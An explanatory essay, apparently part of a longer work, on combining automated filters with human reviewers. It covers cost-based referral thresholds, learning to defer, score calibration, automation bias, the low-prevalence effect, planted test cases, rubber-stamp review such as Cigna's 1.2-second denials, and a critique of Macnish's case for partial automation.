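A reviewer who flags 30% of cases at random misses 70% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, so the two error rates sum to 1. They also sum to 1 for any other way of guessing. A reviewer therefore has to do better than chance to be worth using, even if reviews are free. If each review costs more than 8.33, even a reviewer who never errs is not worth using.

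### The same rule in medicine

Doctors face a similar choice when they can treat a patient, leave the patient untreated or do another test first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two thresholds between which the doctor should test.

*Clinical decision theory* (Habbema, 1995) gives the example of a patient who may have a blood clot in a deep vein. Of patients with a clot, 10% die if untreated and 2% if treated. The treatment, an anticoagulant, also kills 1% of patients who have no clot. Without further testing, the doctor should treat if the probability of a clot is above 11%. But an X-ray examination called venography can show whether there is a clot, at a 0.2% risk of death. To minimize the overall risk of death, the doctor should do the examination if the probability is between 2.5% and 80%. This range is so wide because the test is safer than the treatment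 and because Habbema assumes that the test is always accurate.

The estimates behind such thresholds are often rough, so Habbema recommends checking how much the result depends on them. If the benefit of treating a clot is between 5 and 15 times the risk of treating a patient without one, the single threshold of 11% could be from about 6% to 16%.

Filter designers can do the same. Suppose they know only that a miss costs between 25 and 100. At 25, the band for the better reviewer runs from 5.3% to 72%, and at 100 it runs from 1.3% to 44%. Cases between 5.3% and 44% should go to the reviewer whatever the true cost is, so the exact cost matters only for cases outside those limits.

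### From rejecting a case to choosing who decides

In computing, the idea goes back to Chow's 1970 paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, which studied machines that can "reject" a case, or decline to classify it. A machine that rejects more cases makes fewer errors on the rest, and Chow described the best possible trade-off between rejections and errors.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If every error costs 1 and a rejection, which leaves the case to a person, costs c, the machine should decide only when p is below c or above 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it rejects cases where p is between 20% and 80%. The formulas above give the same band if both errors cost 1, a review costs 0.2 and the reviewer makes no mistakes. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*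 (2011) covers errors and rejections with unequal costs.

A constant rejection cost doesn't reflect how the expected loss from a referral varies, since a reviewer may be excellent at some kinds of case and very poor at others. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) replace the constant with the expected loss from the expert's decision on the particular case, plus any fee for consulting the expert. This approach is called learning to defer.

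If all errors are equally bad and there is no penalty for asking the expert, the computer should defer when the expert is at least as likely as the computer to be right about the case. Suppose the computer is 85% sure of its answer. It should defer if the expert is right about 95% of such cases. If the expert is right about only 70% of them, the computer should decide for itself, even though a fixed threshold of 90% would have sent the case to the expert.

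When a computer and an expert share the decisions, training the computer on every case can make it worse at the cases it should decide. Mozannar and Sontag give an example in which the cases fall into two groups, and the expert is always right about the larger one. The computer can only separate good cases from bad with a straight line, and no single line works for both groups. If it trains on everything, it is likely to end up with a line that works for neither. A second model can be trained to predict when the expert will be right, so that each case goes to whichever of the two is more likely to be right, but this doesn't improve the computer's line. It would do better to train the computer only on the smaller group and leave the rest to the expert.

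They therefore train both parts together, by treating "defer" as one more answer the computer can give. The training data are cases where both the right answer and the expert's answer are known. The system learns one particular expert's strengths, which is a weakness for a large organisation, where a different reviewer may be on duty next month. More recent papers, such as *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), deal with several experts.

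### Calibrating the scores

The cost rule uses the probability that a case is bad, and a filter's raw score may not be that probability. A filter is calibrated if about 30% of the cases it scores at 30% are bad, about 5% of those it scores at 5% are bad, and so on. Suppose a badly calibrated filter scores cases at 1% when they are 4% likely to be bad. The system passes them at an expected cost of 2 each, although the better reviewer in the example would have handled them for about 1.4 each.

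Calibration requires a sample of cases with known answers. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) calibrated a fact-checking filter based on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. They asked the model whether each of about 42,000 statements was true or false. The raw score was the probability the model gave to "true" as its next word, relative to "false". They then sorted the raw scores into 200 bins and replaced each score with the share of statements in its bin that were true.

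The method used to get the score also matters. When Agarwal and colleagues instead asked GPT-4o to state a probability, its answers seemed to be rounded, and the share of statements it classified correctly fell from 73.3% to 67.5%, close to the 66% or so it would have got right by calling every statement true.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off if the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. But the errors matter only if they move a case across a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that if the computer may decide every case with an estimated probability above 80%, it makes no difference whether the estimate is 88% or 96%.

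A designer can therefore concentrate on calibrating the scores near the two thresholds. Scores near the lower threshold are usually harder to calibrate. In a sample of 100 cases, the difference between a 2% and a 4% rate of bad cases is two cases, so it takes a large sample to tell whether a score near 2.7% is accurate.

Calibration can also go out of date when the base rate changes. Suppose 1% of cases were bad when the designer calibrated the filter, and a new scam raises this to 3%, while bad and harmless cases each look the same as before. A case with a score of 2% now has about a 6% chance of being bad. The computer would still pass it, although it should now go to the reviewer.

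### The reviewer's errors inside the band

The formulas should use the reviewer's error rates on the cases the reviewer will receive. Suppose tests on ordinary cases show that a reviewer misses 10% of bad cases and wrongly flags 2% of good ones, so the designer sends cases with a 2.7% to 59% chance of being bad to review. But the cases in this band are harder, and there the reviewer misses 30% and wrongly flags 10%. Review is then worse than an automatic decision near both ends of the band. For a case with a 50% chance of being bad, review costs 9 instead of the 3.6 the designer expected, while blocking would cost 5. For a case with a 4% chance, review costs about 2.6, while passing it would cost 2.

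The right band of cases to send to a reviewer depends on the reviewer's error rates, which in turn depend on the cases in the band. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this circularity by measuring how often people are right at each score. In the first stage of their experiment, 1,501 Americans recruited online each judged 30 statements. They saw the calibrated score, could search the web and earned more for accurate answers.

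Participants judged 73.5% of statements correctly and the computer 73.3%, but their accuracy differed greatly at particular scores. At a score of 50%, where the computer does no better than chance, people were right 62% of the time. When the score was below 33% or above 69%, people were right less often than the computer. The best policy was therefore for the computer to decide those cases and for people to decide the rest.

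The second stage tested this policy and four others on new participants, who judged 40 statements each. People who did not see the score judged 69% of all statements correctly, but only 64% of those with scores between 40% and 68%. Someone who used the overall figure to plan the referral band would have overestimated people's accuracy within it.

| Who decides | Statements classified correctly |
|---|---|
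| People decide everything, without the score | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, with the score | 72.3% |
| Computer decides everything | 73.3% |
| Computer decides the clear cases, people decide the rest without the score | 74.7% |
| Computer decides the clear cases, people decide the rest with the score | 74.9% |

The fifth policy, which showed people one of three simplified scores, did about as well as the policy that showed them the exact score. Dividing the cases by score beat full automation by 1.6 percentage points, and also showing people the scores for their cases added almost nothing.

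These policies are based only on the number of correct answers, so they ignore the cost of reviews and treat both kinds of error as equally bad. Including the cost of reviews would narrow the band. At a score of 50%, a person makes about 0.12 fewer errors per statement than the computer, so if a review costs more than about 12% of what an error costs, few, if any, statements are worth sending to these participants.

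A better filter also leaves less for people to do. Agarwal and colleagues used the first-stage results to estimate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. With web access, Sol alone judged 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements correctly. The best policy would send people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o on the same sample. It would raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over full automation, compared with 2.3 points for GPT-4o. That is about 35 reviews for each additional correct answer, compared with 20 for GPT-4o. At the participants' average of 47 seconds per statement, each additional correct answer with Sol would take nearly half an hour of work.

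No one in the experiment worked with Sol, so the estimate assumes that people would respond to its scores as they did to GPT-4o's. The participants were amateurs, and professional fact-checkers might keep a larger share of the cases. But in other settings too, fewer cases should remain in the band as the filter improves. In this example, most of the remaining cases were close to the band's edges, where a review helps little.

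### When there are too few reviewers

The cost rule may send more cases to review than the staff can read. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes an earlier method for this problem, bounded abstention, which minimises the cost of errors while keeping the share of cases sent to review below a fixed limit.

In the invented example, the reviewers should give up the cases near the edges of the band, where they save the least. Setting the thresholds as if a review cost 4 instead of 1 narrows the band from 2.7%–59% to about 9%–39%. The designer can keep raising this assumed cost until the staff can review every case in the band. The reviewers then concentrate on cases around 17%, where they save the most, and the computer passes or blocks the others.

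Which cases reviewers should read changes if the computer may not block anything by itself. Every case that nobody reads then passes, so reviewers prevent the most errors by starting with the cases most likely to be bad and working down the list as far as they can.

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, simulated a system of this kind for Twitter. They drew a sample of 540,000 tweets from all 375 million public tweets and retweets posted in 24 hours in September 2022. The sample covered eight languages, with additional tweets from four countries where Twitter users mainly wrote in English. Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet, and on average across the languages 0.29% of tweets were hateful under Twitter's own policy.

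Full automation worked badly in every language because no threshold caught most of the hateful tweets without also removing many harmless ones. The filters often misclassified ordinary abuse as hate, and such abuse made up 38% of the top-scoring 0.5% of tweets. GPT-5.1, a more recent language model, caught a large share of the hate but wrongly flagged a great many other tweets.

The filters were much better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. Based on these averages, only about 4.5% of the tweets in that group are hateful, so removing it all would remove about 21 non-hateful tweets for each hateful one. But a reviewer who reads the group would find about one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 when reading at random.

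In the simulation, the number of tweets that people could review in a day was:

moderators × tweets read per hour × working hours ÷ reviewers per tweet

Tonneau and colleagues assumed that a moderator reads 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day, and that three moderators read each tweet. This works out to 267 tweets reviewed per moderator per day. They based the size of the staff on the number of moderators the company reported for each language in 2023, and assumed that 31% of the moderators' work concerned hate speech.

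The order of review depended on both a tweet's score and the number of likes, replies and shares it received in its first ten minutes. Missing a hateful tweet does more harm if more people see it, so under the cost rule a popular tweet deserves review at a lower probability of being hateful. Including early engagement made a large difference because two-thirds of the hateful tweets received none, while 11% received 80% of the total.

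With the number of moderators Twitter reported for each of six languages, the simulated system prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets. It reduced engagement meaningfully in English, French and German, but hardly at all in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Preventing 80% of engagement with hateful tweets across all eight languages would take 21,665 moderators and cost about $400 million a year, or 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. Doing so for English alone would cost 1.3% of revenue. Reviewing 80% of all hateful tweets, including those hardly anyone sees, would cost 16.6% of revenue.

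These costs depend heavily on how carefully people review. If one person reviewed each tweet and each reviewer handled 200 tweets an hour, preventing 80% of engagement with hateful tweets would take only 3,611 moderators and 1.3% of revenue for all eight languages. But the simulation does not measure the errors that faster review may add. It assumes that every hateful tweet sent to review is removed, however many people read it and however fast, and it does not count harmless tweets that reviewers wrongly remove.

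A rough estimate of those errors can start from 10,000 tweets in the top 3.2%, of which about 450 would be hateful. If each reviewer misses 30% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flags 10% of the others, like the worse reviewer in the earlier example, one reviewer per tweet would remove about 320 hateful tweets and 950 harmless ones. Three reviewers deciding independently by majority vote would remove about 355 hateful tweets and 270 harmless ones, but the same staff could review only a third as many tweets. The vote would help less if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Error rates of this size are plausible, because the labellers in the study agreed only moderately about which tweets were hateful, offensive or neutral.

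## Designing the review: how the filter changes the reviewer's own errors

Most of the calculations so far use fixed error rates for each reviewer. But a filter changes how many cases reviewers see, which ones, and what they believe about a case before they look at it. Any of these changes can make a reviewer more or less accurate than in a test without the filter.

### What the filter relieves

In *Unblinking Eyes*, Macnish starts his argument for automation from how badly people watch screens. Glasgow's fifty monitors per operator were not unusual. In 2011 Corby had two operators for up to 67 cameras, and Worcester had one employee watching up to 100 monitors.

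Even an operator who is looking at the right monitor can miss what happens on it. People who concentrate on one detail often fail to notice something odd elsewhere in the same scene, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. They can also miss a large change if it happens while they blink or the camera pans. Operators also get bored, because little happens for most of a shift.

Overloaded operators also have to choose whom to watch, and those who choose by age will miss older thieves. Macnish cites a study from the mid-1990s in which Clive Norris and Gary Armstrong observed 25 British operators for 592 hours. Teenagers made up less than 15% of the population but 39% of the people the operators watched, and 65% of those they watched for no obvious reason. The study is old and covered only three control rooms, and the streets the operators monitored may have had more teenagers than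 average.

Software doesn't get bored or blink, so the more overloaded the operators are, the more it can help them.

### Following the computer when it is wrong

A reviewer with automation bias tends to follow the computer's output even when it is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured this with 27 radiologists, who each rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers prepared a suggested rating for each image and led the radiologists to believe it came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

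| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was correct | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The effect in ordinary practice may be quite different. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, points out that systems in clinical use are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient's treatment depended on these readings. The percentages also cover only good and bad advice, so we can't tell from them how the radiologists would have done with no advice.

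A missing flag can mislead people too. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. They also looked at these cancers less often and for less time, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

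The study was small and its test set contained unusually many AI errors, but a drop of that size would remove much of the benefit of the either-flag rule. In the earlier example of 100,000 cases, the filter misses 100 bad ones and the person catches 80 of them, so 20 get through. If the person knows that the filter passed these cases, and their sensitivity falls in the same proportion as in the study, from 80% to 44%, then 56 get through. The person's errors might be independent of the filter's if the two work separately, but not once the person sees the filter's answer.

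People treat human advice much the same way. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it supposedly came from an AI system or a human expert. So a second reviewer who sees the first one's verdict is not an independent check either.

The bias also appears when people can choose whether to ask the computer. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who got unaltered advice, and the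 adjusted difference was 14 points. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the wrong advice lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

Long use of a filter may change how people perform without it. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. They found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months afterwards. Different patients or the season could explain some of the drop. But an organisation that measured its reviewers before installing a filter should probably measure them again later, especially if it expects them to take over when the filter breaks down.

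### When the thing sought is rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even with no computer involved. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1% in an artificial baggage-screening task, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

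Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists in a working hospital miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the images showed cancer. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 added cancers, or 30%. Six of them later read the same 100 images in a laboratory, knowing it was a study, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the hospital. The two settings differed in more than the proportion of cancers, but people would be expected, if anything, to take more care when they think the patients are real.

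A filter changes how often a reviewer sees a bad case. In the stream of 100,000 cases, 1% are bad, but among the cases that the original filter flags, about 15% are. Because of the prevalence effect, someone doing flag-only review should therefore miss a smaller share of the bad cases in front of them than someone who reads everything. Someone who searches the unflagged cases should miss a larger share, because only about one in 940 of those cases is bad.

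This supports the earlier conjecture that a reviewer with a shorter queue would catch a larger share of the bad cases in it, but probably not by getting better at telling bad cases from harmless ones. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity mainly changes people's criterion, meaning how much evidence they need before they call something a target. Rarity had no consistent effect on how well people could tell targets from harmless items. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices.

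A reviewer with a looser criterion catches more targets but also confirms more harmless cases. In the mammography study, the radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, though chance could explain the difference. The earlier calculation therefore looks optimistic, because it raised the reviewer's sensitivity but not their false positive rate.

Loosening the filter also loses some of the benefit. At the looser setting, under 5% of flagged items are bad instead of 15%, so the reviewer will probably become more reluctant to confirm a flag.

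Another possible explanation for the effect is mind wandering. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls, and asked after a quarter of the displays whether they had been thinking about the task. Mind wandering could account for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. If that holds for professional work, shorter shifts and more varied tasks might help more than telling people to lower their criterion, though the experiment did not test either approach.

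The computer's mistakes can also become rare targets. If 99% of a filter's flags are correct, the reviewer has to find the one wrong flag in a hundred, and may stop expecting to find any. Improving a filter could therefore make reviewers worse at catching the errors it still makes.

### Confirming look-alikes

A filter also changes what kind of harmless cases people see, as it did for the passport officers whom White and colleagues tested.

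Suppose one stranger in a million looks enough like a given applicant to fool a passport officer. An officer who compares the applicant with one random stranger will almost never see one of these lookalikes. But a database of 20 million photographs contains about 20 of them, and face recognition software that searches it for the closest matches will put many of them on the officer's screen. The officer may be as good at comparing faces as before, but the comparisons are much harder.

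The computer's flag can then make a harmless look-alike seem more suspicious. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Some of the scans contained harmless features that the AI had wrongly marked as aneurysms, which are dangerous bulges in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with its false flags. The number fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced ones.

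Even without the AI, readers at every level of experience found the look-alikes at least somewhat suspicious in more than a third of their readings. But the flags also swayed the less experienced readers, so a test of how many false flags a reviewer will cancel should leave the flags visible.

The very experienced readers here resisted the false flags, while those in the mammography experiment often followed wrong ratings. With so few readers, the difference could be chance. Sánchez suggests that such differences may also arise because a reader can quickly check a spot marked on an image, whereas checking a finished diagnosis can take as much reasoning as reaching it.

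### Too little weight, or the same evidence twice

People sometimes give the computer too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) asked radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI system's estimated probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments, but the AI's estimates did not help on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

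The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with what the rules of probability would recommend, and found that the radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own. The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of what they had already seen, although both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose 10% of cases are bad, so the odds that a case is bad are 1 to 9. The reviewer notices a shadow that is four times as common in bad cases as in harmless ones, which raises the odds to 4 to 9, or a 31% chance. The computer then gives a score that is also four times as common in bad cases.

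If the computer has detected something independent of the shadow, the odds rise again to 16 to 9, or 64%. If its score is high only because of the same shadow, the chance is still 31%, and a reviewer who says 64% has counted the shadow twice.

Suppose the reviewer also underrates the computer and treats its factor of four as a factor of two. The answer is then odds of 8 to 9, or 47%, which is too low if the computer found something new and too high if it did not. Telling this reviewer to trust the computer more would help in the first case and do harm in the second. Telling the reviewer what the computer has already taken into account would be more useful.

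Giving the reviewer information that the filter never had, such as a patient's history or a customer's explanation, avoids much of the problem. It also makes the reviewer more likely to notice mistakes that the filter could not have noticed.

### Judging before seeing the score

The simplest protection against automation bias is to hide the computer's answer until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes how readers in MASAI, a large Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening, read each scan first without the AI's marks and then with them. But MASAI did not compare this order with the reverse, so it cannot show whether the order helped.

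*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the order of judgment with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. Judging first thus seems to replace some automation bias with stubbornness, which helps only if the reviewer is usually right when the two disagree.

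In flag-only review, hiding the score removes only part of the filter's influence, because the reviewer still knows that the filter flagged every case in the queue. The organisation could mix in some unflagged cases without saying which they are. This gives the reviewer more to read and makes targets rarer in the queue, but it lets the reviewer find some of the targets the filter missed.

### Planting test cases

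Airports have long used planted cases. Many countries require Threat Image Projection, a system that inserts a fictitious gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a traveller's bag. When a screener spots it, the system immediately shows a message that it was a test. Its main purposes are to train and check on individual screeners, but planted cases might also make screeners better at finding real threats.

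*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with students who searched for letters on a screen. In one experiment, 10% of 250 ordinary displays contained the target. When the researchers mixed in 50 planted targets and pointed out each one after the student had answered, the students found more of the targets in the ordinary displays. In a later experiment with two possible targets, planted cases raised the share of ordinary targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms.

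Planting targets did not help students find a kind of target that was never planted. The eye-tracking results suggest this is because students looked earlier at items that resembled the frequently planted target, but did not inspect more items. An airport that planted only pistols might therefore become little better at finding explosives.

Another drawback is that planted cases add to the workload. The 50 planted targets raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. Reaching 25% in a stream with a base rate of 1% would take about 32 planted cases for every 100 real ones. Smaller numbers might still help, but we can't tell how much from the students' results. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

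Several other remedies for the prevalence effect have done worse. Becker and colleagues list failed attempts, including making people wait before answering and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the image they had not looked at. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods and that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. Those bursts also increased false alarms.

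Feedback after every case can worsen the prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect in experiments that gave such feedback, probably because nearly all of it confirmed that harmless cases were harmless, which reminded people how rare the targets were. Feedback on planted targets doesn't have this problem. Researchers have also reduced misses by giving people false feedback that exaggerated how many targets they had missed, but an employer who did this could lose the reviewers' trust.

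A planted case must never trigger real action. If the software did not remove a planted image of a gun before anyone outside the review saw it, the image could bring armed police to a school, as the cancelled alert did in Baltimore County.

### Showing uncertainty, and training

In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch suggested showing users the probability of each output and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Both suggestions have some support. Among the experiments that Becker and colleagues review, recording people on video while they searched improved their overall detection, although they still missed a larger share of the rare targets than of the common ones.

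The best evidence for showing uncertainty is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 physicians. They assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, and an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Their scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians' scores (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

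The ratings came from three language models of different families, so the physicians got a second opinion as well as a measure of uncertainty, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two. If the rating models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light will be green when it should be red, and the physician may trust the mistake even more. That could happen often, since different models tend to make the same mistakes, as they did in the study of synthetic images presented as evidence.

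Explanations of the computer's reasoning have a weaker record. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that these explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more to the computer when its output is harder to check. A designer should probably put less effort into explaining the computer's answer and more into helping the reviewer check it quickly, for instance by marking the exact spot in the image or line in the claim.

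The physicians in Pakistan had all completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the models' output critically, but the course did not prevent the harm. It may have reduced the harm, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

Training in the task itself looks more promising. In the passport study by White and colleagues, highly trained and experienced facial examiners outperformed both the students and the officers who had used the software daily for years by 20 percentage points. Some of that gap may exist because people who become examiners were already better at comparing faces.

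### Adding false alarms to keep people alert

Tolerating more false flags might also help, if Macnish is right that reviewers stay more alert when, say, 60% of the flags are false. The experiment that Macnish cites on complacency gives this idea little support. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people operate a flight simulation while an automatic system monitored it for malfunctions. When the system caught a constant share of the malfunctions, people became much worse at noticing the ones it missed than when its reliability alternated between low and high every ten minutes. This suggests that a consistently unreliable filter may not keep people alert. However, the system's errors were misses, and false flags might have a different effect.

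When monitoring was their only task, people efficiently noticed the malfunctions the system missed, no matter how reliable it was. Giving reviewers no other work during a review session may therefore help more than giving them extra false flags.

Research on alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to alarms because so many are false, points against the proposal. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton interrupted people's main task with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of participants responded to roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be true. If reviewers did the same with Macnish's figure of 60% false flags, they would act on only 40% of flags and, unless they could tell which were real, miss more than half of the real ones.

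Those participants had something else to do, and a reviewer can usually look at the case before deciding. Nurses can also check on a patient, but when Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed them in a children's hospital, the nurses took longer to respond to an alarm if they had been exposed to more alarms that needed no action in the previous two hours.

The prevalence effect is another reason for caution, because every added false flag makes real cases rarer in the queue. At Macnish's figure of 60% false flags, real cases are still common, and the added flags may do little harm. But filters for rare events often exceed 60% before any false flags are added. In the stream of 100,000 cases, 85% of the original filter's flags are already false.

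A filter can raise many false alarms and still miss many real cases. Sánchez describes an independent test of a program that hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. About 88% of its alerts were false, and it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

If the only purpose of extra false flags is to keep reviewers alert, it would be better to plant harmless cases from an archive. The organisation would know the right answer to each, so it could find out which reviewers approve flags without looking, and no real person would come under suspicion.

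### When the review exists only on paper

A reviewer can check so little that the computer is in effect making the decision. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported for ProPublica that at the American health insurer Cigna, software flagged claims that did not match the company's list of acceptable tests for a given diagnosis, and a company doctor then signed the denials. Over two months in 2022, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said that the system sped up payment of routine claims. But no one can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so this nominally partial automation was in effect full automation.

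A review is nominal if the reviewer approves wrong flags about as often as right ones. A high approval rate alone does not prove this, because a careful reviewer will approve about 99% of the flags if 99% of them are right. A reviewer who approves 99% of right flags and 99% of wrong ones misses 1% of the bad cases in the queue and wrongly confirms 99% of the harmless ones. These error rates sum to 1, the same as for guessing, so under the cost rule no case is worth sending to this reviewer.

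The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation makes a similar distinction. It restricts decisions that significantly affect people and are based "solely" on automated processing. Under regulators' guidance, human involvement counts as meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision.

Reviewers may have that authority and still rarely use it. If an override needs a written justification while an approval takes one click, a busy reviewer will tend to approve. Sánchez supports having clinicians record why they accepted a recommendation as well as why they rejected one, which makes the effort more equal. Reviewers also need enough time for each case. A manager can calculate how much time they will have before the system starts by dividing the available hours by the expected number of flags.

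Nominal review does the most harm when the designer has relied on it. With the original filter, a reviewer who approves 99% of all flags leaves about 4,900 false positives, compared with 4,950 for the filter alone. If the designer has loosened the filter to catch more bad cases, counting on a person to check every flag, the same reviewer leaves about 19,600 false positives instead of the 396 the designer expects.

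## Judging when a person and a filter together beat either alone

A reviewer who approves every flag adds nothing to the filter, and one who cancels too many correct flags makes the results worse. Researchers use "synergy" to mean that a person and a computer together do better than either alone. "Augmentation" requires only that they do better than the person alone, so if the computer is more accurate than the person, people can achieve it by copying the computer's answer every time. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that it is then hard to see why a person should be involved, unless law or ethics requires it.

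### Macnish's argument, premise by premise

In *Unblinking Eyes*, Macnish argues that partial automation ought to give the "best of both worlds". The argument has four premises:

1. A computer watches without tiring, so boredom never makes it miss something it can recognise.
2. A person is better at reading intentions and context.
3. Each is weak where the other is strong.
4. In partial automation the computer does the first sorting and the person judges the results, so each does the part it is good at.

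Macnish adds the proviso that the computer must actually be capable of the first sorting.

A filter doesn't get tired, but it can still miss most of what it is meant to catch, like the sepsis program that missed two-thirds of the cases. Its misses are also more regular than a person's. A bored operator may overlook a thief's trick one day and notice it the next, but a filter that can't detect the trick will miss it every time. Macnish notes that people with bad intentions are good at changing their behaviour to avoid detection.

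The claim that people read intentions and context better than computers is the most dated. Macnish's example is a program that raises an alarm when someone bends down beside a car for a while. The person may be breaking in, but could also be tying a shoelace, stroking a dog or having a coughing fit, and a programmer in 2012 would have had to write a rule for each. Macnish expected human common sense to stay ahead of computers for the foreseeable future.

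Today's filters mostly learn from examples instead of following handwritten rules, and general-purpose models can describe what someone in a picture is doing or take a written explanation into account. At some tasks that need context, these models now do better than ordinary people. GPT-5.6 Sol was far more accurate than the participants in the fact-checking study by Agarwal and colleagues, but GPT-5.1 still had trouble spotting hateful tweets. Macnish had a different task in mind, watching strangers on live video and guessing what they were about to do. In 2024, the software on French railway cameras was still mistaking puddles for luggage.

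Whether the person is the better judge of context now depends on the task and the model. A more reliable advantage for the person is having information that the filter lacks. For example, a station guard may know that the cleaners leave their buckets by the lift every evening, which the software could not work out however well it read pictures. The guard loses this advantage if somebody gives the software the cleaning schedule.

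There is good evidence that people and computers fail on different cases. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022), 145 people and five image-recognition networks sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven. At least four of the five networks recognised some pictures that at most one person in six got right. All six people easily recognised other pictures that nearly every network got wrong. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, and about 0.7 between two people or between two networks. These were older networks, but the 2026 study of synthetic images in court found a similar gap.

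The remaining premise is that partial automation gives the computer and the person the tasks each does well. This is true of the computer, which can watch without tiring. But the person must both judge the case and decide whether to trust the computer's output, and Macnish's premises cover only the first task. Someone can be excellent at judging intentions and still be unable to tell when the software is wrong.

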